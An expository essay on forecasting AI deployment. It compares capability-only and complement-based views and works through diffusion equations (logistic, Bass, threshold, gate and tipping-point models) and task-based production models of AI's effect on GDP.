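# Forecasting AI deployment when adoption depends on regulation, infrastructure, liability and trust

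## What is being forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

A forecast of AI deployment is an estimate of how much real work AI systems will do at some future date. It differs from a forecast of how well they will perform in tests, and wide use can come years after good test results. Chatbots passed a billion users within four years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But driverless taxis, which several companies had promised for about 2020, still carried only a small share of US rides in 2026.

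There are two explanations for why chatbots came into wide use before driverless cars, and each implies a different way of forecasting. The first is that chatbots were good enough and cheap enough by 2022 and driverless cars were not. If that is right, forecasters should study the system itself. The second is that a chatbot needs little besides a web browser, while a driverless taxi needs a permit, an insurer, a depot with chargers and passengers who are willing to get in. In that case, a forecaster who ignores these requirements will go wrong even with perfect knowledge of the software. A simpler method, which relies on neither explanation, is to fit an S-curve to past adoption and extend it. Forecasts based on either explanation should be more accurate than the extended curve before anybody relies on them.

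### Capability, deployment and what lies between

A good part of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. *Capability* here means what a system can do under stated conditions, at a stated reliability and cost. *Deployment* is the amount of work the system does outside tests, such as paid rides or scans read. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, firm or public body to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a population over time. *Intensity of use* is how much adopters use the technology.

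A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but most used it seldom, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A forecaster who had predicted rapid adoption would have been right about that, but wrong to infer that the working day had been transformed. Comparisons with older technologies need the same caution. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three, but this comparison doesn't account for the high price of computers or for hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor think it quite possible that generative AI has spread more slowly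 than the PC did, depending on the measure.

In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an account of how AI would develop up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about its social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction of change. Although they are his opponents in this debate, their verdict is hard to dismiss as partisan because Kokotajlo conceded the point to one of them.

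Some forecasting questions concern only capability. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on answers to exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. It could resolve positively even if no hospital or law firm had changed how it works.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects extremely powerful systems soon. Yet Anthropic spends more cautiously on computing than its largest rivals because, as Fortune (2026) reported, he thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. He can be confident about what the models will do without knowing when customers will pay for it.

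### Forecasting from capability alone

A capability-only forecast derives deployment from technical performance and cost, with no separate term for anything else. Its careful defenders accept that obstacles exist but think they will be overcome. Once a system does a job reliably at a fraction of the old price, every firm that could use it loses money each month that a rule or habit prevents it from doing so. Some of those firms will lobby, and new competitors without old habits will enter the market. If obstacles always disappear soon after the system becomes good enough, modelling them separately does not improve the forecast.

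The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, adds two arguments in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). First, it argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, so the caution of hospitals and courts is weak evidence about adoption overall. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which produced hours of neo-Nazi abuse after an untested update. The company withdrew it briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Second, the group argues that people can use a general system within their existing work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without needing a procurement committee. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, much of it without any institution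 deciding to adopt the tools.

These figures measure adoption, though, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Neither the 76% figure nor the 12% figure measures how many diagnoses AI changed.

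The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel more bluntly dismisses the appeal to slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities" in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress* (2025). *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises his argument that firms hire people all the time, which is far more trouble than onboarding an AI, so they would quickly take on models that could really do what employees do. Amodei answered that an AI company still has to do a lot of selling, and that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. Patel is nevertheless fairly pessimistic about the near term, which shows that a capability-only forecast can be slow if the forecaster thinks the capabilities are further off than they look.

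These arguments are most persuasive for software that people use on devices they already own. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers, since somebody has to build robots and retrofit factories. It expects advanced AI to help there too, with both the engineering and the bureaucracy, but that is a prediction about systems that did not exist when the group wrote.

### Forecasting with complements

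A *complement* is anything besides the technology itself that raises the value of using it. A complement-based model has a separate variable and predicted path for at least one complement. A forecast of self-driving car adoption, for instance, would include when a city will issue permits as well as when the cars will be safe. Four complements get most of the attention, and a fifth should be considered alongside them.

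- **Regulation.** A company needs the permission of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of diagnostic software in the United States, however accurate the software is.
- **Infrastructure.** A robotaxi fleet needs somewhere to charge, clean and repair its cars.
- **Clear liability.** A doctor who acts on a program's bad advice may face a malpractice suit. While it is uncertain whether the program's maker would share the damages, the doctor has reason to check every answer or leave the program alone.
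- **User trust.** According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), executives who ask for uses of AI want to know whether they can rely on it inside real systems, without shifting risk onto individual employees.
- **Reorganised work.** Electric motors brought factory owners little gain until they redesigned the factory around them.

*AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known statement of this outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *invention*, the development of new AI methods, from *innovation*, the development of products that use them, and distinguish both from adoption and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's lecture slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*,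 give a separate measure of progress for each stage and describe what slows it.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of professionals with and without the tool | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
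| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The essay's firmest empirical claim is that the diffusion of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind innovation, largely for reasons of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor infer this from their earlier research, which listed about 50 applications in which institutions predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, in order to make decisions about them. Most still used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression with a small set of hand-picked variables. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used the transformer, the design behind current language models. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the lag will continue. Societies enforce it partly through regulation such as the FDA's rules and the European Union's AI Act, which sets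 strict requirements for high-risk systems.

The AI Futures Project replies that these applications are relics of the 2010s, and that language models bypassed them and went directly into doctors' offices. This reply has some merit, since a hospital may never replace its old risk score even though its doctors consult a chatbot all day. But the prediction of slow diffusion applies most strongly to programs that make the decision themselves, and less to doctors who read a chatbot's suggestion and then decide.

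Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their forecast of slow impact does not depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should count for or against it. They also insist that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight without many of them using it. (Their "deployment" is closer to availability than to the sense defined above.) Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) they limit the argument to effects on labour markets, where firms must build products, change workflows and deal with regulation. It does not cover misuse, since an attacker has no organisation to persuade.

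The most awkward clarification of *AI as Normal Technology* is that many readers find its thesis almost tautological. Few would dispute that capability has to pass through products, people and institutions before it changes anything. The dispute is over how long that takes. *AI as Normal Technology* offers "decades" and declines to give dated scenarios, which it regards as meaningful only within its opponents' worldview. It is therefore a reason to build complement-based models rather than an example of one, since none of its speed limits has a number attached that could later be scored.

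In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, both camps agree that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within the decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper. Until then, both expect diffusion to stay fairly gradual, as industries become convinced that the systems are reliable enough and build the infrastructure and workflows to use them. Their expectations for the next few years are therefore closer than their titles suggest.

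### Is reliability a capability or a complement?

Despite that last agreement, the two sides classify unreliability differently. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, completes a job correctly nine times in ten, firms may still leave it unused because the failures are expensive. Patel would call this a missing capability. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the "capability-reliability gap" and count it among the barriers between capability and impact. The same unused agent then confirms both theories, so the choice between them depends on how reliability is defined rather than on the evidence.

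In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested agents built on 14 models released over 18 months, running each task five times with reworded instructions and deliberate faults, as a companion essay, *New Paper* (2026), describes. Accuracy improved substantially over that period, but reliability improved only modestly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. The researchers think a system doing unsupervised work where errors are grave needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its unreliability stops mattering. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years, but they reject it because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability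 to be about as hard as the last.

The researchers measured all this on the agents themselves, without considering who would insure them or which law applied. A different legislature could change a robotaxi's permit without changing its crash rate on a given set of streets. From here on, we therefore count reliability and unit cost as capability, and permission, insurance, depots, workflow and acceptance as complements.

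Under this rule, Narayanan and Kapoor can no longer use one of their best examples, a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had in effect been given the answer. That is a failure of capability, which no reform of liability law would have fixed. The rule also means that capability-only forecasters can no longer treat a benchmark score as capability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions, so a fair forecast would have had to project reliability on actual legal work.

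When capability and regulation both delay deployment, the delay can be divided at the date the system meets the regulator's standard. If a regulator requires a certain safety record, the time the system takes to achieve it is a wait for capability. If approval then takes two more years, those two years are a regulatory delay. Staff who monitor a robotaxi fleet because the software still gets stuck are part of its unit cost, but staff whom the law requires however well the software works are a condition of permission to operate. Similarly, distrust counts as a complement only if it persists after the faults that justified it are fixed.

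The rule doesn't account well for the way deployment itself improves capability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, needed a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar loop, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round of driving. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, and that the real problem is how inefficiently present systems learn from data. Both explanations can be true, in which case a permit refused in one year may lead to poor reliability three years later. An observer can still ask which single improvement, in the system or around it, would raise deployment most at a given moment. The *binding bottleneck* is whatever that improvement would fix, and it can change from one year to the next.

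## Diffusion equations and how a complement enters them

A plain S-curve and a complement-based model often start from the same equation, but the complement-based model lets a permit, a charging depot or a change in the law alter one of the equation's terms. The forecast depends heavily on which term changes. Two forecasters can agree that a licensing rule holds a technology back and still expect very different adoption in ten years, because one thinks the rule limits how many people can ever buy it and the other thinks the rule only delays when they buy.

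The equations below mostly track the share of potential adopters who have adopted. Deployment also depends on how intensively adopters use the technology, but few of these models include a term for that.

### The logistic curve

Suppose people take up a new technology only after meeting somebody who already uses it. Let F be the fraction of potential adopters who have adopted. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to F(1 − F). If a fixed proportion of those meetings produces a new user, then

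dF/dt = qF(1 − F)

where q sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to meet, fastest when half the population has adopted, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. The solution is the logistic curve,

F(t) = 1 / (1 + Ae^(−qt))

where A depends on how many people had adopted at the start. The logarithm of the odds, ln(F/(1 − F)), then rises in a straight line with slope q, so an ordinary regression is enough to estimate the speed.

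Economists used the curve before they had this explanation for it. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed in each area. He summarized each area's history with an origin (the date when adoption began), a slope and a ceiling. The data had a logistic shape, but Griliches offered no theoretical reason for choosing that curve, as David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. Edwin Mansfield supplied the explanation based on contact in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) and tested his model on twelve innovations in four industries.

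Both men thought that the slope reflected profit. In Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a slope of 1 means that hybrids took four years to go from 12% to 88% of the corn land, and a slope of 0.5 means that they took eight. Slopes were highest in and around Iowa and lowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers with good land gained more bushels per acre by switching, and they switched faster.

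### The Bass model

The logistic curve cannot start from nothing. If F is zero, nobody has a user to meet and growth stays at zero for ever. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, removed the difficulty in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by supposing that some people adopt without anybody's example:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p + qF is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers influences from outside the group of adopters, and the coefficient of imitation, q, covers the influence of existing adopters. *The Bass Model*, a technical note, also calls them external and internal influence. Setting p to zero gives the logistic curve. Once adoption is under way, the difference between the two models can be negligible. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026)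 fitted both to the growth of home solar panels from June 2016. The estimate of p was consistent with zero, and the two curves fitted equally well.

The solution, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give in their survey of the model's many descendants, is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

With p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and time in years, non-adopters take up the product at a rate of 1% a year at launch and 21% a year once half the market has it. Adoption reaches about 14% after five years and 59% after ten. New adoptions peak at ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about nine years.

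Only about 9% of eventual adopters in this example adopt because of the p term, yet the forecast is very sensitive to p. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a summary of marketing research, puts the mean of p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and the mean of q between 0.38 and 0.53. With q held at 0.4, increasing p from 0.0007 to 0.03 raises adoption after ten years from 9% to 84%.

So a forecaster working before launch needs a good estimate of p. The usual sources, according to *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), are managers' opinions, the parameters of similar products, and Bayesian methods, which treat the parameters as uncertain and revise them as data arrive. For a new kind of AI product, the choice of which older product counts as similar may determine most of the forecast. Early sales don't help much until the adoption curve bends, because before then they contain little information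 about where it will flatten. This is why the Bass model forecast poorly in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026).

### Thresholds

In the contact model, people delay because they have not yet learned enough from others. David developed a rival explanation while studying the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper was a fixed cost, but the harvest labour it saved grew with the acreage, so it paid only on farms above a certain size. Farmers with less land could know all about reapers and still be right not to buy one. Adoption spread as the machine improved and became cheaper relative to labour, which lowered the break-even size.

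More generally, each potential adopter has a personal cost of adopting, and waits until the benefit, b(t), exceeds it. If G(c) is the fraction of the population whose cost is below c, then

F(t) = G(b(t))

David writes the same condition in terms of farm size, so the fraction of farms that adopt is one minus the fraction below the break-even size. If most people's costs lie near the middle of the range and the benefit rises steadily, adoption follows an S-curve. He also shows that the model reproduces the logistic exactly if farm sizes have a log-logistic distribution and the break-even size falls by a constant percentage each year. The slope is then the rate of that fall multiplied by a measure of how tightly farm sizes cluster. Economists cannot infer the innovation's relative profitability from this slope, as Griliches and Mansfield had done.

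A good logistic fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause of delay. The cause matters because a publicity campaign would speed adoption if people are waiting to hear about a technology, but would do little if they are waiting for it to become profitable. Distinguishing the two requires knowing who adopted and when. If farms adopt once their expected gain passes a threshold, those with the most to gain adopt first, and a price cut brings in a new group at once. If adoption spreads through contact, the next adopters are the neighbours of existing ones, whatever the size of their farms.

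Complements fit easily into the threshold model, because anything that lowers an individual's cost of adopting leads more people to adopt. David's example is hybrid corn, which required chemical fertiliser and tanks to hold it, more water, better weed control, and enough credit to buy new seed after a failed harvest. A farmer without these could reasonably refuse it. Griliches had replied to critics that such things were all part of profitability. That is true, but it means profitability differed from farm to farm, so a region's average was not enough to explain who adopted.

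David and Olsen later extended the model to allow for buyers who expect prices to fall. A firm should buy a durable machine once the extra profit from a year's use exceeds a year's interest on the price plus the amount the price would fall in that year. At 5% interest, a robot that costs $100,000 must earn about $5,000 a year if its price is steady, but $35,000 if its price is falling by 30% a year. Rapid technical progress can therefore delay purchases of robots, but it gives firms no reason to delay a monthly chatbot subscription.

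### A ceiling, a rate or a gate

One way to add a complement is to let it limit the ceiling. Let N be the adopters as a fraction of the whole market, and m the fraction that the complement opens up:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

The result is the ordinary Bass curve multiplied by m. If the law opens only 30% of the market, the 14% and 59% in the example above become 4% and 18%. This assumes that people in the open part of the market are influenced only by one another. If they respond instead to the share of adopters in the whole population, most of which the law excludes, imitation weakens too (qN replaces qN/m) and adoption is only about 2% after five years and 5% after ten.

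A ceiling appears in data as growth that levels off well short of full adoption, at different heights in places with different conditions, and resumes when those conditions change. Griliches reports that by 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrid seed on nearly all their corn land. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had settled at 30% to 60%, because hybrids were profitable there only on the better land or under irrigation. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, found that a logistic model whose ceiling could change over time fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States better than one with a fixed ceiling. The better fit is unsurprising given the extra freedom, and a forecaster would still have to predict how the ceiling would change.

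Alternatively, a complement can multiply the adoption rate:

dF/dt = x(t)(p + qF)(1 − F)

Langrené and colleagues explain that Bass and two colleagues introduced x(t) in 1994 to represent changes in price and other variables. It could also represent a shortage of trained installers. If x is 0.5 throughout, adoption takes twice as long to reach every level but ends at the same ceiling. In data, such a complement shows up as an adoption curve that gets steeper or flatter when the complement changes but still reaches the same final level.

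A forecaster can build x from several scores. Suppose a technology gets 0.95 for technical readiness, 0.9 for infrastructure, 0.9 for user trust and 0.3 for clarity about liability. These multiply to 0.23. Perfecting the technology raises the product only to 0.24, whereas doubling the liability score raises it to 0.46, so liability is the binding bottleneck. Multiplication in fact gives every score the same weight, in the sense that a 5% improvement in any of them raises the product by 5%. Liability dominates because it has so much further to rise. (In the stricter weak-links models, where the scarcest input alone sets the limit, perfecting the technology would achieve nothing at all.)

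This arithmetic is easy to misuse. We have no scale for legal clarity on which 0.6 is clearly twice as good as 0.3. Each added factor below 1 also lowers the product, so ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35. A forecaster can therefore account for a delay by adding enough complements, so finding a set that fits teaches the forecaster very little.

Some complements are better treated as gates. Until a regulator approves a medical device, its maker can't sell it at all:

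dF/dt = 0 before time T, and (p + qF)(1 − F) afterwards, with t counted from T

When a complement acts as a gate, the adoption curve has its usual shape but starts late. Evidence for a gate would be curves that look alike across places except for their starting dates, which follow the approvals. Hybrid corn is a close example. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and Griliches found that parts of Iowa reached 10% of corn land in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did so only after 1948. The order in which districts reached 10% closely matched the order in which they first had hybrids that clearly outyielded ordinary corn (rank correlation 0.93). Southern farmers adopted late because they had lacked hybrids worth planting. A hybrid that grows well in Alabama is a capability rather than a complement, but a late permit would have delayed the curve in the same way.

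The combined delay from several gates is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company needs three independent approvals, each taking three years on average, and that the waits are exponential, meaning that the chance of approval next month is the same however long the company has already waited. If it seeks them in turn, it waits nine years on average. If it applies for all three at once, it waits 5.5 years on average, with the first approval arriving after one year, the second 1.5 years later and the third three years after that. The chance of having all three within three years is about 25% if the company seeks them together and 8% if it seeks them in turn. Better technology does not change these figures unless it also speeds up the approvals. If the approvers tend to follow one another's decisions, the average wait for simultaneous applications would be shorter than 5.5 years.

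The table applies each kind of complement to the same Bass curve, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, and gives adoption as a share of the whole market.

| Assumption | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missing complement | 14% | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| Law opens 30% of the market | 4% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| Half the adoption rate | 4% | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| Gate opens after five years | 0% | 14% | 59% | 92% |

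After five years, adoption in a market that the law has mostly closed looks the same as adoption in an open market growing at half speed. Fitting a plain S-curve at that point gives a forecaster almost no basis for choosing between them, even though one is heading for 30% adoption and the other for full adoption. Someone who had read the statute would know which to expect. I think this result is too strong to dismiss, but it depends on the forecaster identifying the right term in the equation in advance, and a wrong guess could easily produce a worse forecast than the plain curve.

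National totals make the diagnosis harder. David observes that pooling the hybrid corn data for all the states would produce a much more drawn-out curve than that of any single state. A national robotaxi curve would be drawn out in the same way if cities granted permits in different years. A forecaster who looked only at the total might conclude that passengers were reluctant, even though those in each city had started using the cars quickly once they could.

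### When the complement grows with the technology

So far the complement has followed its own path, whatever happened to adoption. Often it doesn't. Drivers hesitate to buy electric cars where there are few chargers, and nobody wants to build chargers where there are few electric cars. A minimal model needs two equations:

dF/dt = rF(1 − F)(S − c)

dS/dt = k(F − S)

F is the share of drivers with electric cars, and S is the charging network as a fraction of full coverage. The constant c is the coverage at which an electric car becomes as attractive as a petrol one, and r and k set the speeds. The first equation is the logistic curve again, except that its growth rate depends on the charging network and turns negative when S is below c, as drivers go back to petrol. In the second, station owners add or close chargers until the network matches the number of electric cars.

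This system has two stable outcomes: no electric cars and no chargers, or electric cars and chargers everywhere. The tipping point is an unstable equilibrium at F = S = c. If c is 0.2, a market that starts with cars and chargers both at 15% shrinks to nothing, while one that starts with both at 25% grows until everybody has switched. A temporary subsidy for chargers can push a market past the tipping point, but not if it ends and stations close before enough drivers have bought cars.

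*Transition challenges for alternative fuel vehicle and transportation systems* (Struben and Sterman, 2006) reached a similar conclusion with a much richer model that includes word of mouth. In the model, marketing and subsidies had to continue for long periods before adoption could sustain itself, and adoption was even lower when fuelling stations developed alongside the vehicles.

A tipping point should produce patterns that a ceiling, a rate or a gate would not. Places with similar incomes, rules and technology would reach different levels of adoption depending on where they started, and temporary support would have lasting effects in some places but not others. Adoption could also fall, which is impossible in the basic Bass model. Electric cars provide some evidence of this kind. *The market for electric vehicles*, by Li, Tong and colleagues, studied the feedback between car sales and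 charging stations in 353 US metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2013. Zhou and Li (2018), in *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, estimated that more than half of US metropolitan areas faced a critical-mass constraint, so that adoption would fall back to nothing if they failed to overcome it. They concluded that a subsidy aimed at those areas could be much more effective. Because they estimated where the tipping point lies rather than counting markets that collapsed, their study supports the mechanism more firmly than any particular threshold.

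The same structure could apply to robotaxis and their depots, or to hospital software that helps only when a whole department changes how it works. In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) uses a purely theoretical model to derive two such stable outcomes for doctors who use AI.

### Models of AI adoption in particular

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, found only a limited number of quantitative diffusion models specific to AI. Their examples include Lee and Oh (2020), who used the Bass model to study AI patents in the United States, and Dahlke and colleagues (2024), who applied an epidemic-style model to data on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The firm data are closer to what a deployment forecaster needs, since a patented invention may not be in use.

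Roman and Bertolotti's own model treats the complement as a ceiling that other technologies raise. Each technology i has a level of development y, which follows a logistic curve towards its ceiling u:

dyᵢ/dt = ryᵢ(1 − yᵢ/uᵢ)

A technology's ceiling rises when related technologies are well developed, as when better chips allow better software. In simulations of ten technologies, each linked on average to five others, development stalled sooner and at a lower level with rapid growth and weak spillovers than with slow growth and strong spillovers. An extended version of the model added supply and investment, with investment rising as supply met demand. If investment responded too strongly, or spillovers were too large, demand went through irregular booms and busts and eventually collapsed.

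The parameters were chosen to illustrate these behaviours and were not calibrated. The comparisons with real data, including 6.1 million transactions in NFTs (tradable digital tokens), concern only the general shape of the curves. The simulations show that investment alone can cause a bust, without a regulatory shock or a technical failure, but they can't be used to predict when one is likely. The model's ceilings can rise or stay still but never fall, so it cannot represent a law that closes a market, which makes it less suited to questions about permission. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) does model a legal and financial complement separately, by comparing firms with and without access to insurance, but those firms are also simulated.

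Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, start instead from the tasks that people might give to an AI agent. Their equation for use at time t is

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

N₀ is the initial use by people trying the agent because it is new, which fades at rate α. Use by people who find the agent worthwhile grows at rate β towards a ceiling, U. That ceiling is the share of tasks on which the agent yields a net gain after subtracting the expected losses from its failures, the time spent on the task (including checking) and the trouble of switching between programs. Better reliability can raise the ceiling, and so can building the agent into software that people already have open. The same calculation therefore includes both a capability (reliability) and a complement (integration), each with its own variable.

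The equation also allows use to dip after launch if curiosity fades faster than useful work builds up. Neither the logistic nor the basic Bass curve allows such a dip. But the part of the curve that represents useful work is a Bass curve with q set to zero, so colleagues' example has no effect and growth is fastest on the first day.

Most of the paper's tests use synthetic data. It also reports a fit to 40 observations from an unnamed Fortune 500 company, where 1,200 employees had access to a document-analysis tool over 18 months, and a 12-week randomised trial with 850 users. In the trial, β was about twice as high for the group with the most deeply embedded version (0.24 against 0.12). If correct, this is useful evidence that workflow affects the speed of adoption. But Alpay and Alpay supply only the synthetic data, and their company results don't agree with their own formula. They report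 a low point in use at about week 18, with a trough depth of 7.8% of users, whereas their published coefficients (N₀ = 22.5, U = 33.2, α = 0.045 and β = 0.028) give a low point at about week 5, only 0.2 points below the starting level. Until someone explains the difference, neither the company fit nor its reported improvement over the Bass model should carry much weight.

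## Production models in which the scarcest task limits output

Every firm in a country can adopt a technology without the country becoming much richer. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that someone with a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

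An adoption curve can't show this, because it only counts users. A production function can, because it relates the work that people and machines do to total output. Economists often use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ, the elasticity, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. An unlimited amount of a single task makes output unlimited if σ is 1 or more, but not if σ is below 1. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, for instance, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Ten units of each task give an output of 5. Doubling the first task raises output to 6.7, multiplying it by a hundred raises output to 9.9, and an infinite amount raises it to 10. Raising output above 10 requires more of the second task.

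### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this function to ask how much richer an economy would become if machines did some of its tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, GDP is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones states as a general rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share, but this holds only when the elasticity is 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain from software is less than 1%.

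The table applies the formula to larger shares, and gives GDP as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of GDP with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 3.61 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a rough share of one third for all cognitive work, assuming it earns half of labour income. The published version of Jones's essay apparently uses one half. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the essay puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labour at 19%, which matches the formula's result for a share of one half and an elasticity of 0.2.

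The evidence that the elasticity σ is low is decent but indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper bounds on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also point to the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing power fell so far that spending on it shrank relative to everything else, as the formula predicts when σ is below 1.

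The formula's other assumption, that the output of all other tasks stays fixed, is harder to accept because it implies that the people whose work AI takes over produce nothing else. Suppose instead that the displaced cognitive workers moved into the remaining human jobs, did them as well as the people already there, and so doubled the output of those tasks. With σ at 0.3, the same production function then gives a gain of about 48% rather than 19%. Most displaced workers would need time to retrain, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run.

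### Measuring past automation with a chatbot

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. In their model, either capital or labour can do any task, and their productivity differs from task to task. A firm switches a task to machines as soon as they become cheaper than workers. The two costs are equal at that moment, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then grows at the rate of machines rather than people.

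Jones and Tonetti's key assumption is that newly automated tasks had used, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as solving equations, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for machines. Without some such assumption, they couldn't tell from the data whether labour productivity rises because people get better at their tasks or because automation concentrates them on fewer tasks.

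No official statistics record the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated how far each task had been automated at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, the automated share in the private business sector rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

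Jones and Tonetti conclude from this that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain) would have disappeared. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

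Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. In their robustness checks, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1 if the true automation rate was half what Deep Research reported. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are, which would reveal random errors but not a bias that the tool repeats every time.

### Two simulated futures

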